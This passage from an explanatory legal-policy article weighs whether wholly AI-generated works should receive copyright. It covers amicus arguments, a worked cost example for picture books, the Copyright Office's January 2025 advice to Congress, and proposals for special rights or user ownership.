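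Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues argued that people who pay to build a system, train it and supply it with data need protection from others who would copy its output for free. Without it, they warned, cautious companies might move to countries that offer such rights. They cited figures to show how much was at stake:

- Copyright industries contributed $3.37 trillion to the US economy in 2023, or about 12 percent of GDP.
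- In a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 78 percent of respondents used AI in at least one business function.
- The bank Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent.

None of these figures measures what copyright in AI output would add, and businesses adopted AI without that protection. The group also reported that 89 percent of small US businesses use AI for tasks such as data analysis, marketing and public relations. Few of those businesses sell the output, so few would lose much if someone copied it.

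Their argument about uncertainty is stronger. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the Copyright Office that uncertainty undermines the "commercial viability" of works made with AI tools. A studio will struggle to sell the rights to a film if nobody knows which parts have copyright. But this problem affects AI-assisted works. The Office's rule for wholly AI-generated works is clear, so companies can plan around it even if they dislike it.

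Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues also argued that copyright in AI output would help artists with disabilities. They gave the example of Sean Aaberg, a board game illustrator who used generative AI to keep working after a stroke. The Copyright Office answered that copyright is already available when AI helps people express themselves. In 2024 it registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech is limited after a stroke. The singer James Dupré performed the song, and an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings converted the performance into Travis's voice.

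This answer works for Travis because human performers supplied the expression. It doesn't help an artist who can no longer hold a brush and can only describe a picture aloud, since the Office thinks prompts alone are not enough.

### When does copyright change whether a work gets made?

The incentive argument depends on what a work costs to make, what it costs to copy and how much revenue copies would take from the maker. Copyright matters most when a work is expensive to make and cheap to copy, because a rival who pays only for copying can undercut a maker who must also recover the cost of creating the work. Someone who expects to be undercut may never make the work.

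Suppose a picture book costs $3 to print and sells for $10, so the publisher earns $7 per copy. With copyright, the publisher sells 5,000 copies. Without it, a rival starts printing the same book after the first 1,000 sales and drives the price down to $3, so the publisher earns nothing on later copies.

| | Book by a human author | Book generated by AI in an afternoon | Book generated by AI at great expense |
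|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creating the book | $20,000 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Earnings after printing, with copyright | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Earnings after printing, without copyright | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Profit with copyright | $15,000 | $34,800 | $15,000 |
| Profit or loss without copyright | $13,000 loss | $6,800 profit | $13,000 loss |
| Does the book depend on copyright? | Yes | No | Yes |

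The cheap AI book gets published with or without copyright. Copyright would give its publisher another $28,000, which readers would pay through higher prices without getting an extra book. This is the main economic reason to leave such works unprotected.

The last column is the best case for Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues, because it shows that what matters is the cost of the work, not whether a person or a machine made it. But few works are likely to cost that much without people selecting, arranging or editing material, and copyright can already protect those contributions. Sales of one book don't usually have to cover the cost of building the AI system either, because the developer can charge many customers for access. Thaler's supporters would need to identify expensive works with no human creativity that nobody will make without copyright, and the figures in their brief don't do that.

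Elmahjub considers a subtler version of the argument, that copyright in the whole work would encourage people to polish rough AI output. He answers that the law can reward only the polishing, as it does when someone adapts a public domain work. Otherwise, a person who made a few small edits could own everything the machine produced.

### Would protection crowd out human authors?

Cheap AI books could hurt the human author in the example even if nobody copies her book. She needs to sell 2,858 copies to cover her costs. If readers buy so many AI-generated books that her sales fall to 2,500, she loses $2,500 despite having copyright. The Copyright Alliance told the Copyright Office that incentives to generate AI content "could obliterate the markets for much human creation".

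The Office shared this concern, citing Universal Music Group's report that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute human musicians' royalties. However, those tracks appeared without any assurance of copyright, so withholding it doesn't keep AI output off the market. One commenter, Dallas Joder, predicted that American artists would be "swept away by a public domain flood" of cheap foreign material.

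The Office's two main arguments are also in tension. If AI companies and their customers already have enough reason to produce this material, copyright may not increase the amount by much, as the other argument assumes it would. The Office can reply that extra profits would lead people to promote AI works more heavily, but it did not estimate how large that effect would be.

Royalties provide a clearer example of harm. Streaming services that use songs under a blanket license pay into a pool, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective divides among copyright owners. The Copyright Office told the collective in 2023 that songs without a human author do not qualify for the license. If such songs could have copyright, their owners could claim part of the pool, and human songwriters might get less even if no more tracks were generated.

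### The Copyright Office's advice to Congress

The Copyright Office advised against new legislation in its Part 2 report of January 2025. It accepted that Congress could consider a separate right outside copyright, but did not find the arguments for one persuasive.

Its first reason was that AI developers already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software and the advantage of being first to market. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that the hope of copyright in a model's output drives "very little to no innovation in generative AI". That is more useful evidence than several commenters' point that a machine needs no incentive, because Thaler's side had long conceded that point.

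The Office was also not persuaded by concerns about foreign competition. It found no clear gap between American protection and protection abroad, and added that the United States should not abandon its own constitutional principles because other countries might not share them. Abbott's *Reply Brief* later claimed that the Office's policy stifled the country's competitiveness.

Finally, the Office doubted that legislation would make the law much clearer, because whether a work has copyright depends on how someone made it. It expected the courts to provide more guidance. This is the weakest of its reasons, because Congress could replace the test with a simpler one. Abbott, for example, suggested that the law presume an AI system's owner to be the author of its output. That rule might be unfair to the system's users, but it would be easier to apply than deciding who controlled which details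 of a picture.

### Other rights Congress could create

Some commenters proposed a special right for AI-generated works, with a shorter term than copyright and its own rules about ownership. Congress has created such rights before, for the layouts of computer chips in 1984 and for the designs of boat hulls in 1998. A short term would suit the economics better than copyright does. The expensive AI book in the example also breaks even at 2,858 copies, so its publisher needs protection only until it has sold that many.

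Most commenters who discussed special rights opposed them. The Consumer Technology Association warned that such rights tend to become obsolete, citing the chip law. The Office thought it could learn little about AI from such limited precedents. Even a short-term right could be harmful if it covered millions of works that cost almost nothing to make.

Other proposals would give the rights to a person. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues, for example, propose treating the AI system like an employee. They also argue that responsibility for infringement would make owners and users more careful. Congress could adopt this approach by statute, even though the D.C. Circuit rejected it under the current Act.

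Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, would give the copyright to the person who directs the AI. They argue that a user and an AI agent can adapt to each other over so many exchanges that nobody can tell who contributed what. In their view, if works with separable parts had one rule and all other works had another, people would just argue about which rule applies. They would therefore treat the machine's contribution as equivalent to the person's when the origins remain unclear after reasonable record-keeping.

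This would help a novelist who has spent a year exchanging drafts with an AI system. It might not help Thaler, who described no such exchanges to the Copyright Office. It could reward people for keeping poor records, although Mukherjee and Chang try to prevent this by requiring reasonable efforts to trace the origins first.

Mukherjee and Chang also discuss splitting royalties among the user, the AI developer and a fund for the artists whose work trained the system. They point out that people could manipulate any measure of each side's contribution, such as the number of edits. Elmahjub prefers to pay the artists through licenses or levies on training. He argues that copyright in the output would give the user a windfall without ensuring that the artists receive anything.

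### What lawmakers have done

When the D.C. Circuit left the policy questions to Congress in March 2025, it noted that lawmakers were already studying them. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force had completed a report on AI with a section on intellectual property. The Copyright Office was also willing to recommend new AI legislation. In July 2024 it urged Congress to let people sue over deepfakes of themselves, six months before it advised against protecting AI-generated works.

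At least one state has legislated on who owns content that people generate with AI tools, in a 2025 Arkansas law cited in the brief by Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues. But states have limited room to act, because the federal Copyright Act overrides state laws that grant equivalent rights in works within its subject matter. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder to say whether that subject matter includes a wholly AI-generated picture. If such a picture is not a "work of authorship", a state could argue that the Act leaves states free to protect it. The opposing argument is that Congress meant material without federal copyright to remain free for everyone to use.
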